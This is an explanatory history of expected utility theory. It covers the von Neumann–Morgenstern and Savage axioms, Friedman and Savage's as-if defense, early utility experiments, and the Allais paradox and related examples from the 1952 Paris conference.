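# Allais, Ellsberg and the split between normative and descriptive expected utility theory

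## What expected utility theory says, and how it can be read as a rule or as a description

Expected utility theory concerns choices between options whose results depend on chance or on facts the chooser does not know. An agent who follows it gives each possible result a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, adds up the products for each option, and prefers the option with the highest total. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have relied on the theory since the middle of the twentieth century, sometimes as advice on how to choose and sometimes as an account of how people do choose. The French economist Maurice Allais in 1952 and the American economist Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 described choices that many careful people make but that conflict with the theory. It is still widely supported as a standard of rational choice, but few researchers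 still defend it as an accurate description of how people choose. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used this standard to predict how machines will choose.

### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery, in this literature, is any option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is $40 in the hand, which yields one outcome with probability 1. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, works through a raffle with 10,000 tickets at five euros each. The winner gets a holiday in Greece and the price of the ticket back. Suppose that someone's utility is 60,000 for the holiday and −7 for losing five euros. The expected utility of buying a ticket is then

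60,000 × 1/10,000 + (−7) × 9,999/10,000,

which is about −1. If staying out of the raffle has a utility of 0, this person does better, by the theory, to stay out.

Expected utility theory began with a puzzle about the difference between money and its utility. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens held in 1657 that a gamble is worth its average payoff, so that an even chance of three or seven shillings is worth five. In the early eighteenth century two Swiss mathematicians, Nicolaus Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer, found games for which this cannot be right. In Cramer's version, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins one écu if that takes one toss, two if it takes two, four if it takes three, doubling with each further toss. Each possible toss adds half an écu to the average payoff, which is therefore infinite, yet no sensible person would pay more than a modest sum to play.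 Cramer suggested that people value money by the use they can make of it, and tried the square root of the sum as a measure. The game's average value is then about 1.7, which is the value of just under three écus. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published the first full version of the theory in 1738, using a logarithm instead of the square root.

People whose utility function flattens in this way are averse to risk, so they prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $80. Risk aversion is therefore consistent with expected utility theory and is not the problem that Allais found.

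### The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

Bernoulli took utilities as given and calculated preferences from them. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern instead started from an agent's preferences between lotteries. They showed that, if those preferences are orderly enough, some utility function must fit them. A result of this type is called a representation theorem. They added the full proof as an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

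The modern form of the theorem, which Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, sets out, rests on these conditions:

- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. An agent who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q in the agent's eyes, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.
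- Independence. If the agent prefers p to q, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged. In symbols, with ≽ for "is at least as good as": p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by the sum Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If someone's preferences violate even one of the conditions, no utility function will fit that person's choices, so they cannot be described as an expected utility maximizer with unusual tastes.

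An example with three prizes, $100, $40 and nothing, shows the main idea of the proof. The best prize has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as $40 for sure. Suppose that for Anna this chance is 60 percent, so her utility for $40 is 0.6. Suppose she is then offered a 50 percent chance of $40. By independence, she can replace the $40 with a 60 percent chance of $100 without making the lottery better or worse. She then has a 50 percent chance of a 60 percent chance of $100, which is a 30 percent chance of $100. This equals the expected utility of her original lottery, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So, given how she values $40 for sure, Anna must prefer a 50 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $100, even though its average payoff is lower ($20 against $25).

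The example also draws on two smaller principles. Under reduction of compound lotteries, a lottery with further lotteries as prizes is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Under stochastic dominance, an agent likes one lottery at least as much as another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome. Reduction is easy to overlook because the usual mathematics treats a lottery as a list of probabilities, which builds the principle in. Mongin points out that real agents may be unable or unwilling to treat the two forms as the same. Dominance follows from independence but is much weaker, and decision theorists who later gave up independence mostly wanted to keep dominance.

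Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, assigns continuity a mainly technical role and traces the theory's specific form, the probability-weighted sum, to independence. Suppose that a man prefers a weekend in Rome to a weekend in Oslo. He names one of the two trips, and then someone tosses a coin. On heads he gets the trip he named, and on tails he gets a bicycle. By independence he should name Rome, and he should still do so if the tails prize is a yacht or nothing. The usual reason is that he will never have both the bicycle and the weekend, so the bicycle cannot make one trip more valuable than the other in the way that a left shoe makes a right shoe more valuable.

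The independence axiom does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's list. Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the operation of mixing to whole classes of lotteries that the agent finds equally good, not to single lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if an agent can replace any lottery in a mixture with an equally good one without changing the mixture's value, and that is a version of independence. Their proof was therefore correct, but it relied on the axiom most open to dispute without listing it.

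The economist Jacob Marschak and the game theorist John Nash first stated the condition in print, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Marschak's paper, *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), proposed a fourth postulate on rational choice, with the result that "the rational man" maximizes the mathematical expectation of utility. The paper grew out of discussions at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), working from letters and personal communications, think it plausible that Nash reached the condition on his own. In 1952 the French economist Edmond Malinvaud explained in print where *Theory of Games* had assumed the condition without stating it, but the book's 1953 edition still did not state it.

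Some people doubted completeness from the start, including von Neumann and Morgenstern, who developed the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" that treating this postulate as valid was an appropriate idealization. A person may be unable to say which of two very different lives is better without finding them equally good. Someone who is indifferent between two options will choose either one if a small bonus is added to it, but someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to say which is better.

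### Savage's extension to unknown probabilities

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the probabilities of each lottery are given, but in most decisions they are not. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954 in his *Foundations of Statistics* (second edition, Savage 1972), which replaces lotteries with acts. A state is a complete description of whatever the person is unsure about, an event is a set of states, and an act assigns a consequence to each state.

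Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, unbroken, may be good or rotten. The cook isn't told how likely it is to be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away wastes an egg if it was good.

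Savage inferred the missing probabilities from the person's preferences. If someone would rather receive $100 if A happens than $100 if B happens, they are treating A as more probable. One of the postulates ensures that this ranking of events stays the same when the prize changes. Savage proved that a person who obeys all the postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with a utility function over consequences and exactly one probability function over events. These probabilities are called subjective because they express one person's degrees of belief, and another person who obeys the same postulates may have different ones.

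The postulate that matters most for this history grew out of a story about a businessman who is considering a property. He thinks that the next presidential election bears on its value. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and finds that he would. He finds the same for the Democrat. So he buys, without knowing who will win. Savage called the idea behind this the sure-thing principle. Since the story turns on what the man would do if he *knew* something, and knowledge has no place among the basic terms of the theory, Savage recast the idea as a condition on preferences alone, his postulate P2: a preference between two acts ignores the events in which both give the same result. Most authors now use "sure-thing principle" for P2, and Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a race between three horses. Suppose that someone faces two choices, first between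 bets f and g and then between f′ and g′:

| Bet | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10 | $0 | $45 |
| g | $10 | $15 | $20 |
| f′ | $80 | $0 | $45 |
| g′ | $80 | $15 | $20 |

Bets f and g pay the same if horse 1 wins, so the choice between them depends only on what they pay if horse 2 or 3 wins. Bets f′ and g′ also pay the same as each other if horse 1 wins. If horse 2 or 3 wins, f′ pays the same as f, and g′ the same as g. Anyone who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′.

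The sure-thing principle differs from independence, although the two look alike and decision theorists long treated them as the same. Independence is a condition on lotteries and presupposes probabilities, while the sure-thing principle is a condition on acts and doesn't mention probabilities. The sure-thing principle is also too weak to yield expected utility by itself. With the usual ordering and continuity conditions, and at least three events that matter to the person, it guarantees only that the value of an act is a sum of separate values, one for each event, and the scale of value may differ from event to event.

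A woman who accepts that a coin is fair may still prefer winning $10 on heads to winning $10 on tails because she is fond of heads. She can satisfy the sure-thing principle, since her valuations can still add up across events. But both bets are the same lottery, an even chance of $10, so a theory that ranks lotteries cannot rank one above the other. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that produce the same lottery and if events can be divided finely enough. Such indifference seems harmless when probabilities are known, but it is an extra assumption, and an argument against one condition applies to the other only if the assumption holds.

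### One theorem, two readings

Neither theorem implies that anyone has preferences of the required kind, or ought to. The normative reading adds that an ideally rational agent satisfies the axioms and so maximizes expected utility. The descriptive reading adds that actual people do so, at least roughly. Some economists have defended a modest version of the descriptive claim, the as-if reading, which requires only that the theory predict choices, whether or not anyone performs the calculation. Moscati notes that the normative and descriptive claims can hold separately. For example, a man may agree that it is not sensible for him to buy the raffle ticket and then buy it anyway.

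Savage wrote directly after his first postulate that it could be read as a prediction about the behavior of "people, or animals" or as "a logic-like criterion of consistency" in decisions. He compared it to logic, which can also be read as a crude psychological theory, since people who believe some propositions tend to believe their obvious consequences. Logic predicts beliefs poorly because people often make mistakes, but people don't think less of logic for that reason. Savage mainly used the postulates to check his own decisions for consistency.

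Anna's example can show what would count against each reading. She judged a 60 percent chance of $100 to be as good as $40 for sure, so expected utility theory implies that she should prefer a 50 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $100. Suppose she picks the 25 percent chance of $100 instead.

On the descriptive reading, this is a failed prediction. One failure proves little, since Anna may have misread the percentages, or the sums may be too small for her to care about. Mongin lists background assumptions of this sort that any experiment on choice has to make. But if many people who understand the question depart from the theory in the same direction, the hypothesis is false of them, even if they all later regret their choices.

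All of that is compatible with the normative reading, just as a wrong sum is compatible with arithmetic. The relevant evidence is how Anna responds once someone has taken her through the derivation and she sees that her two answers are inconsistent. She might change one of them. Savage reported that he did this whenever he noticed that his preferences were circular, and that he found it easy. Or she might follow every step, keep both answers, and give a reason, perhaps that $40 for certain has a value for her that no chance of $40 has. Savage imagined someone much like her, a person careful in logic who rejected the postulates because they violated "my personal taste". He wrote, "I don't see how I could really controvert him," and offered only to set his own introspection against the other man's.

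## 1948 to 1953: the Chicago claim that people act as if they maximize expected utility

Savage had earlier helped defend the descriptive reading. He and the economist Milton Friedman met during the Second World War at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked for the American military, and both moved to the University of Chicago in 1946. In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948) they presented expected utility theory as a hypothesis about how people gamble and insure. Over the next five years they argued, together and separately, that the hypothesis should be believed even though hardly anyone calculates expected utilities.

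### Insurance, lottery tickets and a bent curve

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A premium is usually higher than the average loss the policy covers, and a ticket usually costs more than its average payout, so these people pay both to avoid risk and to take it on. A utility curve that keeps flattening as wealth rises can explain the insurance but not the ticket, because anyone with such a curve turns down even a fair bet, one that breaks even on average. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes Friedman and Savage on how earlier economists responded to such behavior. The British economist Alfred Marshall was sure that extra money adds less utility the more a person has. Since people gamble anyway, he gave up utility maximization as an explanation of risky choices. Friedman and Savage thought he should have given up his belief about extra money instead.

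Their curve flattens at low levels of wealth, steepens in a middle range and flattens again above it. The writer George Szpiro illustrates it with Bob, a lower-middle-class worker who would count as middle class with $35,000. Between $30,000 and $35,000, each dollar brings Bob closer to that aim and adds more utility than the last. These invented utilities fit the description:

| Bob's wealth | Utility |
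|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 |
| $27,500 | 46 |
| $29,900 | 49.85 |
| $30,000 | 50 |
| $35,000 | 70 |

Suppose Bob has $30,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $20,000 in a fire. Without insurance, his expected utility is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 45. A $2,500 policy gives him a certain utility of 46, so he buys it, although it costs $500 more than his average loss. Now suppose he faces no fire risk and is offered a $100 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving him with $35,000. His expected utility with the ticket is 0.01 × 70 + 0.99 × 49.85, or about 50.05, compared with 50 without it, so he buys the ticket too, although on average it pays back only about half its price.

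Friedman and Savage built the curve to match five general facts about gambling and insurance, so the match is weak evidence that anyone's utilities look like this. They also proposed a stricter test, which uses utilities measured in one set of choices to predict another. Moscati (2016) gives a numerical version in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. In it, $500 has a utility of 0, $1,000 has a utility of 1, and every gamble pays $500 if it loses. A woman is indifferent between $600 for sure and a 60 percent chance of $1,000, so her utility for $600 is 0.6. She is also indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 20 percent chance of $10,000, so her utility for $10,000 is 5. She must then be indifferent between $600 for sure and a 12 percent chance of $10,000, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. Friedman and Savage conceded that if she isn't, her choices contradict the theory.

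### The billiard player and the test by results

Friedman and Savage expected most readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying a ticket, and that few buyers know the odds or could do the sum. They answered that the theory does not require people to calculate consciously. It implies only that, in a certain class of decisions, people behave as if they knew the odds and compared expected utilities. In their view, neither people's reports of their own thinking nor psychologists' findings about it had any bearing on the theory's validity, and "the test by results" was the only possible test.

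Friedman and Savage compared a person making a choice to an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly and calculates in an instant. Nobody believes he does this, but the observer trusts the predictions because a player who could not reach roughly the same results some other way would not be an expert.

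That last step is the weak point of the comparison. A billiard player sees each miss at once and has thousands of chances to correct himself, and players who never improve don't become experts. A man who insures his house may never have a fire, and if he has paid too much, he may never find out. Friedman and Savage were making a claim about ordinary buyers of insurance and lottery tickets, so they needed some reason to think that these people had also arrived at the right answers.

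Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, turned the argument into a general account of scientific method. One of his examples is the formula for the distance a body falls in a given time, s = ½gt², which physicists derive for a vacuum. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. The air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases, so checking whether it is close enough to zero cannot show where the formula works. In another example, the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight predicts their density without implying that leaves have aims.

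Friedman then argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their goods and maximized expected returns. He dismissed surveys that ask businessmen how they set prices, comparing them to asking people in their eighties how they came to live so long. In his view, a hypothesis has to leave out nearly everything about a situation to explain much by little, so its assumptions will be false as descriptions. He thought it should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough.

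His essay also sets limits that its critics and admirers often overlook. A hypothesis must be judged by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, and a statement of when it works is part of the hypothesis. However, Friedman did not say how accurate a prediction must be. Teira, in *Milton Friedman, the Statistical Methodologist*, finds this odd in someone who knew three schools of statistics with different standards for judging predictions. An estimate acceptable to one school could be unacceptable to another.

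### Poker dice for nickels

Frederick Mosteller, a Harvard statistician who had been a friend of Savage since 1941, ran the first experiment to put the theory to such a test. He discussed the design with Friedman and Savage by letter in 1948 and ran the experiment from February to May 1949 with Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) reported the results in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*.

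According to Moscati, the subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, who each received a dollar at the start of a session. The experimenters showed a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and a prize. A subject could decline the bet or roll five dice, winning the prize if the roll beat the hand and losing five cents if it didn't. Prizes ran from 2.5 cents to $5.07. The experimenters told everyone the true chance of winning, which ranged from two in three to slightly less than one in a hundred.

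To measure utility, Mosteller and Nogee set the value of no change at 0 and the loss of five cents at −1, then looked for the prize at which a subject was indifferent between playing and declining. Subjects' answers to the same offer varied from one occasion to the next, so the experimenters borrowed a rule from the psychology of perception and treated a subject as indifferent if he accepted the offer half the time. Suppose a subject is indifferent to a bet with a one-in-six chance of winning 40 cents and a five-in-six chance of losing five cents. Then 1/6 × u(40¢) − 5/6 = 0, so the utility of 40 cents is 5. Someone who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent at a prize of 25 cents, so this subject is averse to risk.

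The method produced a utility curve for every subject except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be risk averse and the guardsmen risk seeking. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices in a more complicated game, in which the card showed two hands and the prize for beating both differed from the prize for beating only the weaker one. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though right in their general direction, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that people maximize expected utility.

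Supporters of the theory cited the experiment as evidence for it, while critics, including Allais and Ellsberg, found it inconclusive or too far from real decisions. It did establish that the theory makes predictions an experiment could refute, which had not been shown for its rivals at the time. But the curves are hard to interpret. Earlier studies had suggested that bettors overrate small chances and underrate large ones. If a subject treats a one-in-six chance as one in five, the utility of his 40 cents is 4 and not 5, and the experimenter cannot tell how much of the curve's shape comes from how he values money and how much from misjudged odds. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, pointed this out in 1953. The design also ignored any pleasure or discomfort in gambling itself, since the subjects always chose between a bet and no bet.

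Inferring the utility of wealth from choices about small change has a further problem. Gelman (2005), in *Loss aversion etc*, describes someone who, however much money they already have, is indifferent between a sure $10 and a 55 percent chance of $20. Expected utility theory then implies that each further $10 is worth only 9/11 as much to them as the $10 before it. This discount compounds so fast that going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds less utility than going from $950 to $1,000. Nobody values money like that, and the economist Matthew Rabin proved a general theorem to the same effect in 2000. Caution about small bets, if people show it at every level of wealth, must therefore come from something other than the utility of wealth. The students' caution over nickels may have had little to do with why people insure houses.

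### From appealing axioms to actual behavior

Direct evidence for the theory was therefore scarce by Friedman's own standard, because he and Savage were not trying to explain how people play dice for cents in a laboratory. In *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility* (1952), Friedman and Savage claimed only that the experiment justified "mild optimism". They also argued that the plausibility of the axioms is indirect evidence that people will behave as the theory predicts.

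Starmer reconstructs two arguments for this. One is that the axioms suggest many everyday consequences of the theory that anyone can check by casual observation, and that the theory has repeatedly passed these checks. This evidence is indirect because it comes from outside the field of gambling and insurance. Friedman allowed for such evidence in his 1953 essay and cited the 1952 paper as an example, adding that the weight of the evidence depends on how closely the two fields are related.

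Starmer doubts that there is much to observe, because most of the axioms concern consistency between choices. To see someone violate transitivity, an observer would need to watch the same person choose between a and b, between b and c, and between a and c, with tastes unchanged, and daily life seldom provides this. If casual observation means imagining what one would do, it is not an independent check, because people who have decided they would never violate a principle will tend to imagine themselves obeying it.

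The other argument is more personal. Friedman and Savage invited the reader to agree that each axiom "is not one he would deliberately violate". They took this agreement as "some reason for supposing" that people in fact tend to avoid flagrant violations. Starmer replies that the conclusion doesn't follow without an additional premise, the second in this list:

1. The agent accepts the axiom as a principle that they would not deliberately violate.
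2. Agents rarely act against principles that they believe they would not deliberately violate.
3. So the agent probably behaves in accordance with the axiom.

The first statement is about a judgment and the third is about behavior, and Friedman and Savage didn't state the premise that connects them. That premise is an empirical claim, and Starmer tests it with two cases. Arguments that capable AI systems will obey the axioms because rational agents ought to obey them are missing a similar premise.

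The first case is Savage himself. When he first faced a pair of choices that Allais had devised, his answers violated independence, a principle he was firmly committed to. This did not undermine the normative reading he was turning to, since a rule for checking decisions is useful only if people sometimes break it. But it counts against the premise, because few people who accepted the axiom can have understood it better than he did.

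A critic could reply that independence is not such a compelling principle, so Starmer adds a case that violates a principle almost everyone accepts, that the wording of the options should make no difference. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told two groups about a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent chose the certain rescue. The other group had the same options, but worded as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent chose the certain option. Students, university teachers and physicians all responded this way.

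Researchers designed these problems to produce mistakes, so they don't show how often people make such mistakes elsewhere. Friedman and Savage also wrote of *flagrant* violations, which makes their claim easier to defend, because people probably do avoid breaking an axiom when they can see that they are about to. In both of Starmer's cases, the conflict is hidden until someone puts the choices side by side, which doesn't happen when people buy insurance or lottery tickets.

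The argument also fits badly with the rest of Friedman and Savage's position. They could have supported the missing premise with a theory of the mind in which people's principles govern their choices, but in 1948 they had declared the workings of the mind irrelevant to the validity of expected utility theory.

An argument from selection would have better supported the claim that people act as if they maximize expected utility. Friedman argued in 1953 that firms whose habits happen to maximize returns will prosper while others lose resources, whatever their managers believe they are doing. For individuals, the nearest equivalent is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave the agent worse off for certain. Someone who prefers q to r, r to s, and s to q will pay a little to swap q for s, then s for r, then r for q, and end up with q again but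 less money. Since such exploitation seems rare, perhaps most people's preferences are roughly consistent.

Starmer finds this unconvincing. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden showed in 2001 that agents can break most of the usual axioms and still be safe from money pumps. Starmer does accept that people may learn consistency in some markets. People typically demand far more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, and this gap shrinks in certain repeated auctions. But this evidence covers only one anomaly in one kind of market, and markets do not drive out people who keep buying lottery tickets.

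In Starmer's view, economists have continued to treat the appeal of a principle as if it were evidence. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin called it an "undesirable result" that a new theory of risky choice allowed intransitive preferences. Tversky had already found intransitive choices in experiments in 1969, and Starmer later observed the kind that the new theory predicted.

### Can as-if reasoning protect a theory from evidence?

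The main objection to the as-if reading is that it lets economists disregard evidence about how people make their choices. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology*, uses the 1948 paper to trace how the theory of choice separated economics from psychology. This separation can make predictions worse. Suppose two billiard players have identical records of past shots, but one uses the formulas and the other learned by practice. If the balls were replaced with heavier ones, the first could adjust at once, while the second would miss for a time. An economist could not predict this difference from their past shots without also knowing how each one plays.

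Friedman had a good answer to part of this criticism. He allowed that people could study how others think, but he held that a complaint about unrealistic assumptions carries little weight until the critic offers another hypothesis that predicts better over as wide a range. A psychologist who can predict where expected utility theory fails has offered such a hypothesis.

How well "as if" protects a theory from contrary evidence also depends on what the economist means by it. Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, distinguishes several meanings. An economist may mean that people's choices match the theory and only the mental arithmetic is fictional, or may take no position on what happens in the mind. In both cases, choices that break the axioms count directly against the claim. But an economist may also mean that people's choices differ from the theory in ways that don't matter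 for the result of interest, such as a market price. Individual violations then don't refute the claim, but the economist still needs grounds for thinking that the result would survive them. Friedman and Savage were making a claim about choices, so an appeal to market results doesn't defend it.

Critics of expected utility theory have faced the same objection. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) examined behavioral economics, whose practitioners promise more realistic assumptions. Their main example is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 as a rival to expected utility theory. A person who literally followed prospect theory would have to transform every probability and outcome before multiplying and adding, which is more work than expected utility theory requires. Berg and Gigerenzer describe the history since Bernoulli as a "repair program"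 in which theorists kept the weighted sum and altered the numbers that go into it whenever it did not fit people's choices. Extra adjustable numbers improve a model's fit to old data whether or not the model is true, so Berg and Gigerenzer ask for predictions of new data. The same criticism applies to the bent curve of 1948.

Moscati accepts the charge and extends it to the models Gigerenzer prefers, which replace the weighted sum with short rules of thumb. One rule has people check whether the worst outcomes of two lotteries differ by at least a tenth of the best prize, and few people would recall making this comparison. But he sees nothing wrong with as-if models. Psychologists explain choices by intelligence, personality and emotion, and economists by preferences and utilities, and nobody can yet tell which of these correspond to anything in the mind. In the meantime, a fictional mechanism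 can help researchers organize what they know, work out what would happen if something changed, and predict what people will choose. Moscati limits this defense to decision theory in its present state. The defense also requires a model to account for people's choices, so it does not protect expected utility theory from Savage's first answers to Allais, which were choices that conflicted with the theory, not reports of mental arithmetic.

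## 1952 and 1953: Allais argues that a rational person may reject expected utility

Savage gave those answers at a private lunch with Allais in Paris in May 1952. Both were attending a conference on risk that the CNRS, France's national research center, held from 12 to 17 May. It was one of the founding meetings of decision theory, and participants disagreed about whether expected utility theory was right even for an ideally rational person.

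### Two camps in Paris

Nearly all the Americans defended the theory, among them Savage, Friedman, Marschak and the economist Paul Samuelson, so Allais called its supporters "the American school". The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti agreed with them, and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch was mildly favorable. The opponents were three Frenchmen: Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. Mongin notes that all three had trained as economic engineers, while most of the theory's defenders were academics. Massé and Morlat worked for the state electricity company, and Allais had held posts in the French mining administration.

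Allais and Savage had already been arguing by letter. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, traces the correspondence to December 1951, when Savage asked Allais to comment on a manuscript. At the conference Allais gave two papers and kept bringing the discussion back to whether a rational man should follow the theory. When Samuelson conceded that the theory explains little about how real people behave, Allais replied that this question was now well posed. "The problem lies here and nowhere else," he said. Only Friedman tried at any length to discuss the theory as an empirical generalization, and he drew few comments.

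The example that made Allais famous does not appear in the proceedings. During the sessions he argued mostly in abstract and mathematical terms, which did not persuade Savage or Samuelson. Between sessions he tried out choice problems on people, and he later suggested that everyone had made choices that violated expected utility. Jallais, Pradier and Teira, in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, checked this against Allais's later account. They found that, apart from Savage, only de Finetti, Malinvaud and the British economist George Shackle had done so, and Shackle already opposed the theory.

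Allais wrote up his examples that summer in a long memoir. It came out in 1953 in the same volume as the conference proceedings, which is why many people have assumed he presented the paradox at the conference. A shorter version appeared the same year in *Econometrica*, under a French title that means "The behavior of the rational man in the face of risk".

### The two choices

Allais asked people to choose between p₁ and q₁, and then between p₂ and q₂. The prizes are in French francs. At the exchange rate Savage used, 100 million francs was about $285,000 in 1952 and 500 million was about $1.4 million.

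| Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | – | 100% | – |
| q₁ | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| p₂ | – | 11% | 89% |
| q₂ | 10% | – | 90% |

Allais held that a very prudent person may well choose p₁ and q₂. He is certain to be rich with p₁ but might get nothing with q₁. In the second choice he will probably get nothing either way, so he accepts a slightly smaller chance of winning for a prize five times as large.

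No expected utility maximizer can choose this way. A preference for p₁ over q₁ means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

A preference for q₂ over p₂ means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

which is the opposite of what the first choice requires.

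If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 100 million has a utility of 1, the first choice requires the utility of 500 million to be below 1.1, and the second requires it to be above 1.1. Friedman and Savage had explained gambling and insurance by changing the shape of the utility curve, but no curve can meet both of these requirements. Choosing q₁ and p₂ contradicts the theory in the same way, while choosing p₁ and p₂, or q₁ and q₂, is consistent with it.

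### Which axiom is at fault?

The algebra shows only that the theory as a whole has failed. To trace the failure to independence, it helps to rewrite the options in two stages. Let ℓ be a lottery that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11 percent chance of playing ℓ is then a 10 percent chance of 500 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, so the four options become:

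| Option | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 million | 100 million |
| q₁ | ℓ | 100 million |
| p₂ | 100 million | nothing |
| q₂ | ℓ | nothing |

In each pair, the second column is the same for both options. Independence implies that this column should not affect the choice, so the person should choose as if deciding between 100 million for certain and ℓ. Anyone who prefers the 100 million should take p₁ and p₂, and anyone who prefers ℓ should take q₁ and q₂. Decision theorists call this a common consequence problem because the two options in each pair share a consequence, and people's choices change when that consequence changes.

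The rewriting also uses the reduction of compound lotteries, and the fault might lie there. Nobody who answers Allais's questions sees ℓ. Mongin (2014), in *Le paradoxe d'Allais*, observes that the argument needs people to treat a one-stage lottery as equivalent to a two-stage one, which seems harder than simplifying a two-stage lottery already in front of them. They might also doubt that the two draws are independent. So someone could choose p₁ and q₂, obey independence whenever they face a real two-stage lottery, and not accept that q₁ is equivalent to its two-stage version. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the whole dispute between Allais and Savage can be recast as one about reduction and transitivity.

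Most decision theorists have nevertheless blamed independence. Mongin says their reasons are partly practical, since the mathematics becomes awkward without reduction. But researchers have also found regular patterns in how people violate independence, and when Mongin wrote, they had found none in how people violate reduction.

Allais never mentioned the reduction principle. He also directed his example at the wrong target, Savage's principle, which concerns events, although Allais's lotteries specify only probabilities. Savage's reply, in which he assigned the prizes to numbered tickets, depends on that difference.

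### The common ratio problem and Morlat's guillotine

Allais published a second type of example, now called the common ratio problem, which later researchers simplified. In the simplified version, a person first chooses between a prize x with probability p and a larger prize y with a smaller probability q. The person then chooses between the same prizes with both probabilities reduced by the same factor.

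For instance, a woman takes $1,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $1,500. She then takes an 8 percent chance of $1,500 over a 10 percent chance of $1,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, her first choice implies that u(1,000) > 0.8u(1,500). Her second implies that 0.08u(1,500) > 0.10u(1,000). Multiplying by ten gives 0.8u(1,500) > u(1,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Independence is again the likely source of the conflict, because each option in the second choice is a one-in-ten chance of the corresponding option in the first.

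Allais was not the first at the conference to use paired choices against the theory. Massé and Morlat's paper contained an example, and Morlat offered another during the discussion of Allais's and Samuelson's papers:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| b₁ | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| a₂ | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| b₂ | 50% | – | – | 50% |

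Going from a₁ to b₁ moves one percentage point of probability from winning 1,000 francs to the guillotine, and turns an even chance of 2,000 francs into an even chance of a million. Going from a₂ to b₂ makes the same changes, so expected utility theory implies that anyone who prefers a₁ to b₁ must also prefer a₂ to b₂. Morlat reported that many people with a reputation for being reasonable chose a₁ and b₂. When the risk of death is already 49 percent, another point seems to make little difference, and if they survive they will be much richer. He added, "I do not think for myself this position to be unreasonable."

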